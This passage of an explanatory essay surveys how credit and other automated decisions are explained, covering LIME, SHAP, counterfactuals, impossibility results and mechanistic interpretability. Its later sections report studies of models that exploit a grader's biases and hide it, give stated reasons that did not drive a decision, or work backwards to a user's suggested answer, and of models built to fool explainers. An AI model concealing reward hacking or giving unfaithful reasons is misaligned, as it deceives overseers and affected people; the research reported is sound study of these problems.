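L is the sum of the squared differences between the outputs of the model f and those of the formula, each weighted by the variation's closeness π to the original, and Ω is a penalty for using too many inputs. A variation at distance D from the original has the weight exp(−D²/σ²), so σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

If the variations of (4, 1, 1) stay so close that no hidden unit switches, the best linear fit is the formula that applies to this applicant, with weights of 1 for income, −3.5 for debt and 1.5 for years in the job. With a larger neighbourhood, h2 is off in some variations, and the fit is a compromise that matches neither formula. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have no faithful linear explanation if it is highly non-linear even close to the case, though the program can measure how well the formula fits the model there.

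LIME can help developers. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that correctly sorted 94% of unseen forum posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who sees this knows that the training data need fixing, but an applicant who sees an odd weight has only one case to look at and can't retrain the program.

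### Changes that would have been enough

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the result. In their example, a bank refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. For the applicant (4, 1, 1), there are three such statements that change a single input:

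- With €5,000 more income, the bank would have approved the loan.
- With about €1,430 less debt, the bank would have approved the loan.
- With four more months in the job, the bank would have approved the loan.

Each change raises the score from 0.5 to 1 if everything else stays the same. To find such changes automatically, Wachter and colleagues search for a form x′ that is close to the real form x and gets the desired score y′. They minimise

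λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and increase λ until the score is close enough to y′. The distance d adds up the changes in the inputs, each divided by the amount by which that input typically varies in the data.

This choice of distance determines which true statement the applicant gets. Suppose income and debt typically vary by €10,000 and time in the job by two years. The distances are then 0.5 for income, 0.14 for debt and 0.17 for the four months, so the program reports the debt. If debt typically varies by only €5,000, its distance doubles to 0.29 and the program reports the four months. If the distance is instead the sum of squared changes, measured in the loan network's units, the nearest approved form has €323 more income, €1,129 less debt and two and a half more weeks in the job.

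Wachter and colleagues found the same effect with a network that predicted first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an admission test. With an unadjusted distance, one counterfactual required a grade average of 8.4 on a scale that normally ends at 4. After they adjusted the distance for typical variation, the counterfactuals changed the test scores but not the grades. For both black students among the five examples, the counterfactuals also changed race to white, which showed that the network was using race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race made no difference, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

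Assuming that everything else stays the same can also mislead people who want to follow the advice. The applicant might change jobs to earn €5,000 more, but the inputs would then be (4.5, 1, 0) and the score −0.5, which is worse than before. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out such connections between inputs, since a bank would find it very hard to build an accurate causal model and explain it to customers.

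### Why none of these is the reason

These answers do not conflict. SHAP's −1.5 for time in the job helps explain why the applicant scored lower than the baseline (5, 1, 3). LIME's −3.5 describes how the score would respond to a little more debt. The four months are one change that would have been enough for approval.

No single answer on the form is the whole reason for the refusal. If the inputs can vary widely, only all the answers together are enough to guarantee it. A bank that writes "because of your debt" is telling the truth, but "because of your income" would be equally true. The bank has to choose one, and the applicant can't see the reasons it left out.

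### What an attribution cannot reveal

People often read attributions as advice or as evidence about how a model behaves, which can mislead them. Debt can matter even when its share is 0. In the first row of the table, debt gets 0 against (5, 1, 3), although the applicant would have been approved with €1,430 less of it. A positive share can mislead too. Compared with (4, 2, 1), who scores −3, the applicant gets +3.5 for debt, but taking on more debt would lower the score.

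*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this weakness is general. For example, two models that use only income might both give a score of 0.5 at €40,000 and 3 at €80,000. Between those incomes, the first model's score rises steadily, while the second's falls until €50,000 and then rises steeply. Compared with an applicant on €80,000, someone on €40,000 gets an attribution of −2.5 for income from both models, because income is the only input and must account for the whole difference in score. An extra €5,000 would raise that person's score under the first model and lower it under the second, but the attribution can't show which model the bank is using.

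The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference from the comparison data, and if the model merely adds up separate effects, each input's share must depend only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from the comparison case. Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near a case, for example that the score rises with income or that it falls. Then

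specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity is the probability of detecting a fall when there is one, and specificity is the probability of not reporting a fall when there is none, both for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously, that some of the comparison data lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the model comes from a class rich enough to behave one way near the case and another way further off. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough. The theorem also assumes that the person knows nothing about the model except the attribution. If the bank guarantees that its score never falls as income rises, the theorem no longer applies to the question of how income affects the score, but the person then learns this from the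 guarantee rather than the attribution.

A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a very simple family of one-input models with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for between a quarter and a half of the models. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and examined 20 cases per network. To check the explanations, they moved one input up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded how the network's output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether increasing an input would help and whether the input mattered. LIME and plain slopes could do better on tables of data, but none of the methods clearly beat guessing on images.

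*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes the fair point about this theorem that it is not very surprising that a few shares can't describe a complicated function. It gives its own impossibility result for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and suggests giving shares to groups of inputs instead. Bilodeau and colleagues offer a more direct remedy, which is to find out whether a higher income would help by running the model with a higher income.

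### Rankings that change with retraining

Banks retrain their models, and training starts from random numbers. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that if inputs are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking places one input above another whenever the model relies on it more. A stable ranking is the same for every retrained version of the model. A complete ranking, as the term is used here, orders every pair of inputs and allows no ties.

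For the proof, suppose one version of the model relies more on income and another more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for the second version, where that order is unfaithful. The proof assumes only that for any two inputs in a correlated group, there are versions of the model that rank them in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues argue that such versions are unavoidable when training is random and treats the two inputs alike.

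One paper estimates that income and the debt ratio have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. Over 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. The paper's survey of 77 public data sets found such instability in 68% of them. Its remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models and report ties between inputs that can't be separated. The ranking then hardly changes, but it describes models of this kind in general. The particular model that refused an applicant may well have relied more on one of the tied inputs.

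The theorem is about the overall importance of inputs across many versions of a model, so a bank can still correctly rank the inputs of one fixed model or compute one applicant's shares. But those shares can also depend on the type of model the bank chose, even when that choice hardly affects decisions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models with equivalent predictions, on 24 data sets, and finds that the type of model is the main source of differences in their attributions. The differences persisted when all the models learned from the same portion of the data. SHAP gives the same shares to models whose scores agree everywhere, so these models' scores must differ somewhere, perhaps on the half-replaced forms that describe no real person.

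### Disagreement in practice

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reported that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. In a second study, 24 data scientists looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and had to choose which to rely on. In 86% of the responses, they fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

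Recent studies still find conflicts between explanation methods. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit-risk study, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ranked them differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.43. Home ownership ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. In *XALIGN* (2026), which uses a well-known German credit dataset, two versions of SHAP and LIME mostly agreed about the length and amount of the loan but sometimes disagreed about whether an input counted for or against the applicant. The paper recommends treating agreement between methods as a sign of reliability. This is a sensible way to flag unreliable explanations, but methods that test a model on the same sort of invented cases can also make the same errors.

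Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. It is harder to excuse a method that gives different results for the same decision. As the number of inputs grows, there are soon too many sets of them to try, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from a random sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives an example from the German data in which a neural network confidently refuses an applicant. Running the same SHAP procedure again on the same network and applicant changes which inputs rank highest. Replacing the comparison data with a few typical cases made the results more consistent, but they could then be far from the results for the full data.

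LIME is even noisier than SHAP. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), its results for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much from run to run. In one respect LIME appeared less sensitive than SHAP to replacing exact ages with age bands, but according to the paper, the noise may have hidden the effect. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) reports low robustness scores for both methods on a neural network. On one data set, LIME scored 17.8 and SHAP 13.5, where anything below 50 counts as highly unstable. DeepLIFT, which traces the difference from a reference case back through the network's layers, scored 85.

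Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rate SHAP much more favourably. On a scale from 1 to 5, they give it 4 for stability, 5 for including only inputs that matter and 5 for omitting only those that don't. LIME gets 1, 2 and 2. They started from estimates by ChatGPT and settled on the ratings after reading the literature. SHAP's top marks apply only to exact values, which are repeatable once someone has fixed the comparison data. But the SHAP value of 0 for debt, computed against (5, 1, 3), is also exact, and most people would say it omits an input that matters.

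### Explanations that hide discrimination

A bank can also make these explanations misleading on purpose. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to build a discriminatory model that appears harmless when explained with SHAP or LIME. Both methods run the model on artificial cases, which often look different from real ones. The builder adds a component that detects the artificial cases, so that the model uses a protected trait, such as race, to decide real cases and a harmless feature to decide artificial ones. The explanation then describes a rule that the model never applies to real people.

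*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats this attack with models that decided real cases by the protected trait alone. The method each model was designed to fool, either SHAP or LIME, ranked an irrelevant input as the most important. The paper also tests AXE, a way of scoring explanations that always rated the correct explanation above the false ones. An auditor may therefore be able to detect this particular attack, but an applicant who receives a single explanation has nothing to compare it with.

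Another trick, known since 2019 as fairwashing, is to present a second model that makes nearly the same decisions as the real one but bases them on acceptable criteria. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of this research, reports later work proving that fairwashing is possible even when everybody can see the real model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on such explanations and doesn't inspect the model itself.

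Honest audits can fail too. Caraker and colleagues show that if a suspect input, such as a postcode that might stand in for race, is correlated with a harmless one, a SHAP audit may or may not find bias in the model depending on the random start of training. Wachter and colleagues doubted from the beginning that explanations of individual decisions were the best way to find systematic bias, and recommended large-scale statistics. The neighbourhood swap that Agarwal and colleagues ran on thousands of mortgage applications is a test of that kind, and it didn't require explaining any single refusal.

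### Which mistakes can a counterfactual expose?

A refused applicant may want to know what to do next time (recourse) or whether the bank made a mistake (contestability). In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) argue that counterfactuals are much less useful for contestability than for recourse. They go through the ways a fully automated decision can be wrong and ask whether a counterfactual gives a layperson enough evidence to make the decision-maker review the decision.

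If the decision depended on something it shouldn't have, a single counterfactual such as "If you had been white, you would have got an interview" may be sufficient grounds for a complaint. It doesn't have to describe the smallest possible change. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a program rejects a man called Kenji, who would have got the job with another year of experience, and also if he had been white. Huang and Grote think he may rely on the second fact even if the first change is "smaller", since nobody has a convincing measure of how different two people are.

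An employer can truthfully tell a rejected applicant that another year of experience would have changed the decision, without disclosing that a different race would also have changed it. A counterfactual meant to help people get a different decision should involve something they can change, while one that exposes discrimination usually involves something they can't, so a single counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. Checking the suspect traits one by one may not be enough either, because a model can reject a black woman whom it would accept if both her race and her sex were different, but not if only one were. With ten yes-or-no traits, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

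Sometimes an applicant needs facts beyond the explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a discrimination complaint about personality tests in hiring for low-skilled service jobs. It would have helped him to know that a better test result would have led to an interview, but he would still have had to show that his illness caused the bad result and would not have affected his work.

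A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital's model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun, a vegan patient. The counterfactual explanation is that the prediction would have been different if Yaojun ate meat. Vegans more often lack iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. Only somebody who knows how diet, iron and thalassaemia are connected could spot the mistake from the counterfactual.

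Counterfactuals are least useful when the data are wrong. Suppose the applicant (4, 1, 1) owes €8,000 but a clerk entered €10,000. The correct score is 1.2, so the bank should have approved the loan. If the bank writes that a debt of €8,570 would have been low enough, the applicant, who owes less than that, will notice the error at once. If it writes that an income of €45,000 would have been enough, the applicant will probably try to earn more. Huang and Grote recommend showing people the data and asking whether the data are correct, which would be simpler and safer.

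Huang and Grote mainly propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own. The applicant could then ask about debt, income, age and nationality in turn, and the bank could no longer choose the most convenient answer. Bilodeau and colleagues proposed a similar remedy on mathematical grounds. Many people would not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote would also provide case workers who have legal, statistical and specialist knowledge. Such a case worker might have thought to ask about Behm's personality test.

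The number of questions has to be limited, because the answers can reveal the model and perhaps private information about other people. If the loan network's owner returned exact scores, an applicant could work out the whole formula that applies to (4, 1, 1) from four well-chosen questions. Yes-or-no answers reveal less but also help the applicant less. Answering questions also requires salaries for case workers and creates a risk that well-connected applicants learn to game the system. Huang and Grote leave open how much questioning is worth these expenses and risks, but they show that counterfactuals are a more burdensome safeguard than they first seemed.

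### How people react to explanations

Even experts can find these explanations unhelpful. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP values and contrasting cases with a different outcome. They concluded from nine questionnaires and six interviews that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. The group was small, but its members specialised in law and AI, and most loan applicants would presumably find the explanations harder to understand.

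People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor test of it. In an online experiment with 929 participants, Pfeuffer varied the outcome of AI decisions about allocating resources and how transparent the system was. Whether participants got what they wanted was the strongest single predictor of whether they considered the system fair and trusted it. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, point out that people also want to know why the outcome is right, and none of the standard methods addresses that.

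Explanations can nevertheless make people more willing to accept a bad outcome. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, confidence in the reliability of the process was 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an account of the process and 4.33 with an account of the outcome. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to people feeling treated with respect.

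The rulings were imagined, and people who say they would appeal often don't. But the reported comparison was between explanations, not between good and bad rulings, so it doesn't show that people became better at recognising which rulings deserved an appeal. If explanations have the same effect on refused borrowers, a bank could reduce complaints by showing them any of the four rows in the SHAP table, even if a clerk had entered the wrong debt.

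## Can researchers read the decision from inside the network?

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations change a network's inputs and record what happens to the score, without examining the calculation in between. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer that calculation. Developers can build a network without knowing how it works because they specify how it learns, not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Their November 2026 survey of the field finds it unclear whether present methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss, and lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks.

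In the loan network, researchers can directly read how much each hidden unit contributes to the score. For the applicant (4, 1, 1), h1 adds 2 and h2 subtracts 1.5. A language model has a vast number of hidden units, and because of superposition most of them respond to several unrelated things, so researchers first have to find better units for describing what the network computes.

### Separating the concepts

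The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller-scale network that learns to rewrite the internal activity of the first. If h is the list of values at some point inside the model, the autoencoder computes

a = max(0, W·h + b)

ĥ = V·a + c

The entries of a are the candidate concepts, which researchers call features, and ĥ is an approximation of h computed from them. Training sets the weights and constants W, V, b and c to minimise the difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty for active features. There are usually many more features than numbers in h, but the penalty keeps nearly all features at zero for any given input. Afterwards, a person or another language model labels each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

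The two hidden quantities p and q stored three facts about an applicant as arrows: (1, 0) for self-employment, (−0.5, 0.87) for a recent move and (−0.5, −0.87) for a guarantor. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for each arrow and no constants. When only self-employment applies, the autoencoder activates only the correct feature and rebuilds (1, 0) exactly. An applicant who is self-employed and has recently moved has the values (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder then activates the two correct features, but each at half strength, so it rebuilds only (0.25, 0.43).

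A bigger autoencoder can fix this by adding a fourth feature for self-employed people who have recently moved. With suitable constants, it rebuilds all of these cases exactly and needs only one active feature for each. It is the better description by the training criterion, even though the network stored two separate facts. The same thing happens in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that a model completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and the features in larger sets were even more specialised.

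### Tracing one answer

A feature shows what information is present, but not what the model does with it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a step in the model from the input to that step. They run the model on one prompt and substitute the active features for the model's own hidden units. They then add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also hold the model's attention fixed, which is the mechanism that decides from which earlier words it fetches information. After that, the input to every feature is a simple sum, and an attribution graph draws each term of the sum as an arrow. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

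A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s → t) is the weight between the two. In the loan network, the arrow from h2 to the score of the applicant (4, 1, 1) would have the strength 1 × (−1.5) = −1.5.

A graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows. A program removes the weak ones, which typically reduces the number of features by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand. Because the graph describes the substitute model, it is only a hypothesis about how the original works. To test it, researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

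In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. One of their prompts describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model has to name one further symptom to ask about, and it answers "visual disturbances".

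A doctor would suspect preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. The word does not occur in the prompt, but features for preeclampsia were active inside the model. According to the graph, their strongest input came from the features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure. They in turn activated features for preeclampsia's other symptoms, including visual disturbances. A competing group of features represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those other disorders.

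This is very close to what a patient would want from an explanation. It identifies the facts that mattered most and a medically sensible step between them and the answer, and the experiment confirms that the step made a difference. But Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case and present it as a proof of concept. For another patient, a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. The features for an acute heart condition were only weakly connected to the symptoms in the prompt, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against another.

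### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and they write that even in these examples, their discoveries cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is that the substitute only approximates the original network. On a small test model with 18 layers, the best substitute without correction terms agreed with the original about the most likely next word in only 50% of prompts, though Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easy ones. Adding the correction terms makes the outputs match, but nobody can interpret these terms, and in the graph for one garbled request for malware, they made up nearly all of the relevant part. Even when the outputs match, the substitute may reach them in a different way.

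Holding attention fixed also leaves its contribution out of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and offered three answers, (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on correct options, but it did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. This is worrying for automated decisions because Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test was also a choice between lettered options, A for approve and B for deny. A graph with the same gap would trace a denial to a feature for "the right answer is B" without showing why the model favored denial.

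The graphs also omit inactive features by default. A graph for the applicant (2, 1, 0) would leave out income, as does the formula for applicants whose h1 is zero, even though a high enough income would have secured the loan.

### Features that do not stay put

An applicant who describes the same circumstances in different words should get the same explanation. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested whether explanations are this stable in five families of open models, comparing the 20 most active features before and after synonym swaps and paraphrases. For a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, a small, old language model, the overlap was equivalent to about 11 of the 20 features after a one-word synonym swap and about 5 after a paraphrase of the sentence. For a transcoder on the same model, the overlaps were about 18 and 14. In one example, a sentence about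 cultivating a pathogen activated features for dangerous germs, but after a small rewording the dominant features concerned workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request pass.

Some of this instability comes from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of the single-word tests, and a correct account of the model has to reflect those changes. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated guaranteed limits on how far the autoencoder's reconstruction can depart from the model's real activity within a range of rewordings. The limits were loose, especially in later layers. Training the autoencoder to account for such rewordings tightened them by about 90%, but even then, only two or three of the 20 features were guaranteed to remain after a rewording.

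Features can also change when the model and the prompt stay the same. Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that separately trained autoencoders can find different features in the same model. The subspace, which is the range of activity that the features span together, does recur. In the example with p and q, one run might find a feature for self-employment and another a feature for self-employed people who have moved. Both runs would show that p and q carry information about work and housing, but a letter to the applicant would name different facts depending on which run it was based on.

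### Two mechanisms for one refusal

Researchers often test a proposed mechanism by patching, which means copying an internal value from one case into another and checking whether the output changes. The approved applicant (5, 1, 3) has h1 = 3 and h2 = 0, while the refused applicant (4, 1, 1) has h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. Copying only h1 into the refused case gives a score of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and copying only h2 gives 2 − 0 = 2. Either change is enough for approval, so one researcher could report that h1 was responsible for the refusal and another that h2 was, each with a successful experiment as evidence.

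The ambiguity disappears for applicants further from the threshold. The applicant (2, 1, 0) scored −3. Copying either value alone raises the score to 0, which is too low for approval, so the bank approves only if both are copied.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found the same pattern in three small language models. The test questions needed two steps, as in a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* through its hero, Simba, to its villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons (hidden units) and replaced their values with those from a question about the first step alone. This reversed the model's preference, for example from Scar to Simba, in 28 of 32 cases. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to reverse the preference. This happened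 in 13 of the 15 cases where the two answers' logits differed by less than 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger gap. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the result needs confirmation. If it also holds for credit decisions, rejections of applicants who narrowly missed the threshold will be the hardest to attribute to a single mechanism.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how easily an intervention can mislead. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This result does not show that the model stores its knowledge of capitals in the selected neurons. When Yavuz gave them their values from questions about other countries, nothing changed, because those values were nearly the same for every question. Similarly, deleting the constant 1 inside h2 in the loan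 network would turn the refusal of (4, 1, 1) into an approval, although the constant is the same for all applicants and contains no information about this one. Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role, because showing that a part matters does not establish what it does.

Statisticians call something identifiable if the evidence can single it out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) applies the idea to mechanisms, using networks so small that a program can list every candidate mechanism. The networks learned to output yes when exactly one of two inputs was yes. Many parts of the same network could each do this perfectly on their own, and each part had several valid interpretations. The usual causal tests could not single out one part or one interpretation.

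In larger networks, nobody can list every candidate explanation, and the result depends on how the analyst searches. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied how GPT-2 works out which person in a sentence receives something, a well-studied behaviour. Mahale searched for the responsible circuit (the connected parts that produce the behaviour) under thousands of combinations of settings, all drawn from published work, then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short official statement about how the model works. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common one located the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the second most common located it mainly in the late layers. Mahale also wrote a version for the person affected. Its crudest form allowed only two possible statements, and these still differed in 39.5% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if they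 were chosen at random.

Different circuits might be interchangeable copies of one mechanism, and then the disagreement would matter much less. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues for this because, in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, circuits with different parts performed the same function. Mahale tested for this in one small model on one task and found that the circuits' effects were almost uncorrelated. Both results may be right about the circuits they examined. Mahale also found that circuits of equal size were more consistent with one another than random ones, so the searches do find something.

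### Where there is progress

The best results come from networks designed to be easier to read. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing step be active at a time. To measure how easy the neurons were to understand, they had another language model describe each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary network that predicted words equally well and 50% for guessing.

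The mechanisms also involved few neurons. After the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%, and 11 neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of that. One of them represents hunger, and strongly suppressing it makes "eat" much less likely. For 14 of 15 further examples, at most 50 neurons were enough, and the median was 12. But when the researchers removed only those 11 neurons from the "eat" example, the word kept a fifth of its probability, so this mechanism isn't the only route to the answer.

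Because this network's true units are known, Korznikov and colleagues also checked the standard tools against them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder's features scored 0.71 and the sparse autoencoder's 0.47. The network is much simpler than a commercial model, with five layers and a small child's vocabulary, but it gives researchers a way to find out which of their methods work.

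Interpretability can also detect influences on an ordinary model that don't show in its answers. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the program that graded its answers, and to conceal this. A feature representing those biases was active in all 100 chat prompts they tried. Suppressing it and related features reduced the chance that the model would add an unrequested verse to a poem, one of the behaviours the grader rewarded, from about 48% to 12%. An auditor could similarly look for a feature that represents an applicant's ethnicity, although failing to find one would be only weak evidence that the model ignores ethnicity. According to the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, several groups have rebuilt the graph method for open models, so outside researchers can now try this themselves.

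A simpler internal measurement is the margin, the gap between the two logits. Tripathy and Buckmann compared both the margin and the decision for mortgage applications under Black and White names at the same credit score. If approval requires a score of 1 from the model, a name that lowers the score from 3 to 2 doesn't change the decision, but the same bias would lower a 1.5 to 0.5 and cause a refusal. An audit that counted only refusals could miss the bias if few of the test cases were close to the threshold.

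### Reasons the model gives for itself

Asking a language model to explain its decision is much easier than examining its network, but the explanation is another output and may not describe what produced the decision. A model that refuses a loan can write a fluent paragraph about the applicant's debts even if the debts did not affect the refusal. Many current models write out their reasoning before they decide, but that text is also an output and may not describe what produced the decision.

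Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It learned that explanation by imitating texts such as schoolbooks, but it learned its actual method because training rewarded correct sums, and nothing forced the two to agree. People also give reasons that didn't influence their decisions.

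Reasoning written before the answer can be more faithful, but this varies from case to case. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the root it wrote down, and a wrong suggestion from the user didn't change the result. The model couldn't calculate the cosine of 23,423. When a user suggested that the final answer was 4, it worked backwards and wrote 0.8 as the cosine, because the next step was to multiply by 5. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the cosine it wrote changed to match.

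This kind of test needs no access to the network's interior. A researcher changes a detail that should be irrelevant, sees whether the decision changes, and then checks whether the stated reasons include that detail. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates this test for hiring, university admissions and loans, using 2,500 invented applications for the loans. It reports a hidden bias only if two conditions hold. First, among pairs of applications that differ in one factor and get different decisions, the change must favour one side more often than chance would explain, and the standard gets stricter as more factors are tested. Second, the factor must rarely appear in the model's stated reasoning about those pairs. The second condition excludes biases that appear openly in the reasoning, such as marking applicants down for their age, which are no better but are much easier to find.

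A model's stated reasons can all be true even if none of them affected its decision. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026), a model acting for the fictional Northgate Bank followed a hidden rule about who owned the loan that the applicant wanted to refinance. One applicant's old loan had changed owners five times and now belonged to Northgate itself, so the rule required approval. The model approved the application, writing that the debt ratio of 39% was moderate, the credit score of 679 slightly low and the $19,000 loan manageable. A loan officer who checked this explanation against the application would find nothing wrong. Only a comparison with similar applicants whose old loans had other owners could expose the rule.

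Training a lender's model not to write down bad reasons can leave the way it decides unchanged. According to Lindsey and colleagues, trainers penalised the model that exploited its grader's biases whenever it referred to those biases. Afterwards it did not disclose them when asked, but it still exploited them. A rationale free of objectionable considerations may therefore only show a lender that training discouraged the model from mentioning them.

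### From a mechanism to a reason

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and a bank could give every applicant a complete and faithful description of the mechanism, somebody would still have to translate it into considerations that bear on the loan. This is already true for the applicant (4, 1, 1), where the network's arithmetic is such a description.

With preeclampsia, the translation was easy because the features corresponded to a condition that doctors already know to be relevant. For h2, someone would have to propose what debt minus years in the job means. It might indicate how little time a borrower has had to save against what they owe. The bank would then need evidence that people with a high h2 repay less often, which would come from the records of past borrowers, not from the network. It would also have to justify penalising someone for a short time in the job when they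 may just be young.

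## Would a simpler model decide as well?

A bank can avoid this translation by not using a network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for decisions with serious consequences, organisations should use interpretable models, which a person can follow, instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. Rudin thinks that this often wouldn't make the decisions less accurate, although many people assume it would.

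### Replacing the network instead of explaining it

The linear points table from the beginning adds income to years in the job, subtracts twice the debt and approves at 4 points or more. We can compare it with the loan network on 72 possible applicants, with incomes from €10,000 to €60,000, debts from zero to €20,000 (both in steps of €10,000) and zero to three full years in the job. The table and the network make the same decision about 66 of them. Among the other six is applicant (3, 1, 2), whom the network approves with a score of exactly 1 and the table refuses with 3 points.

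The table would be wrong about six applicants if the bank used it to explain the network. Rudin objects to explanatory models because, if one agrees with the original in 90% of cases, a tenth of its explanations are wrong and nobody knows which. But if the bank decides by the table itself, the points faithfully explain every decision. The quality of those decisions depends on who repays, not on how often the table agrees with the network. If the network is right about three of the six disputed applicants, the table is right about the other three, and the two models are equally accurate.

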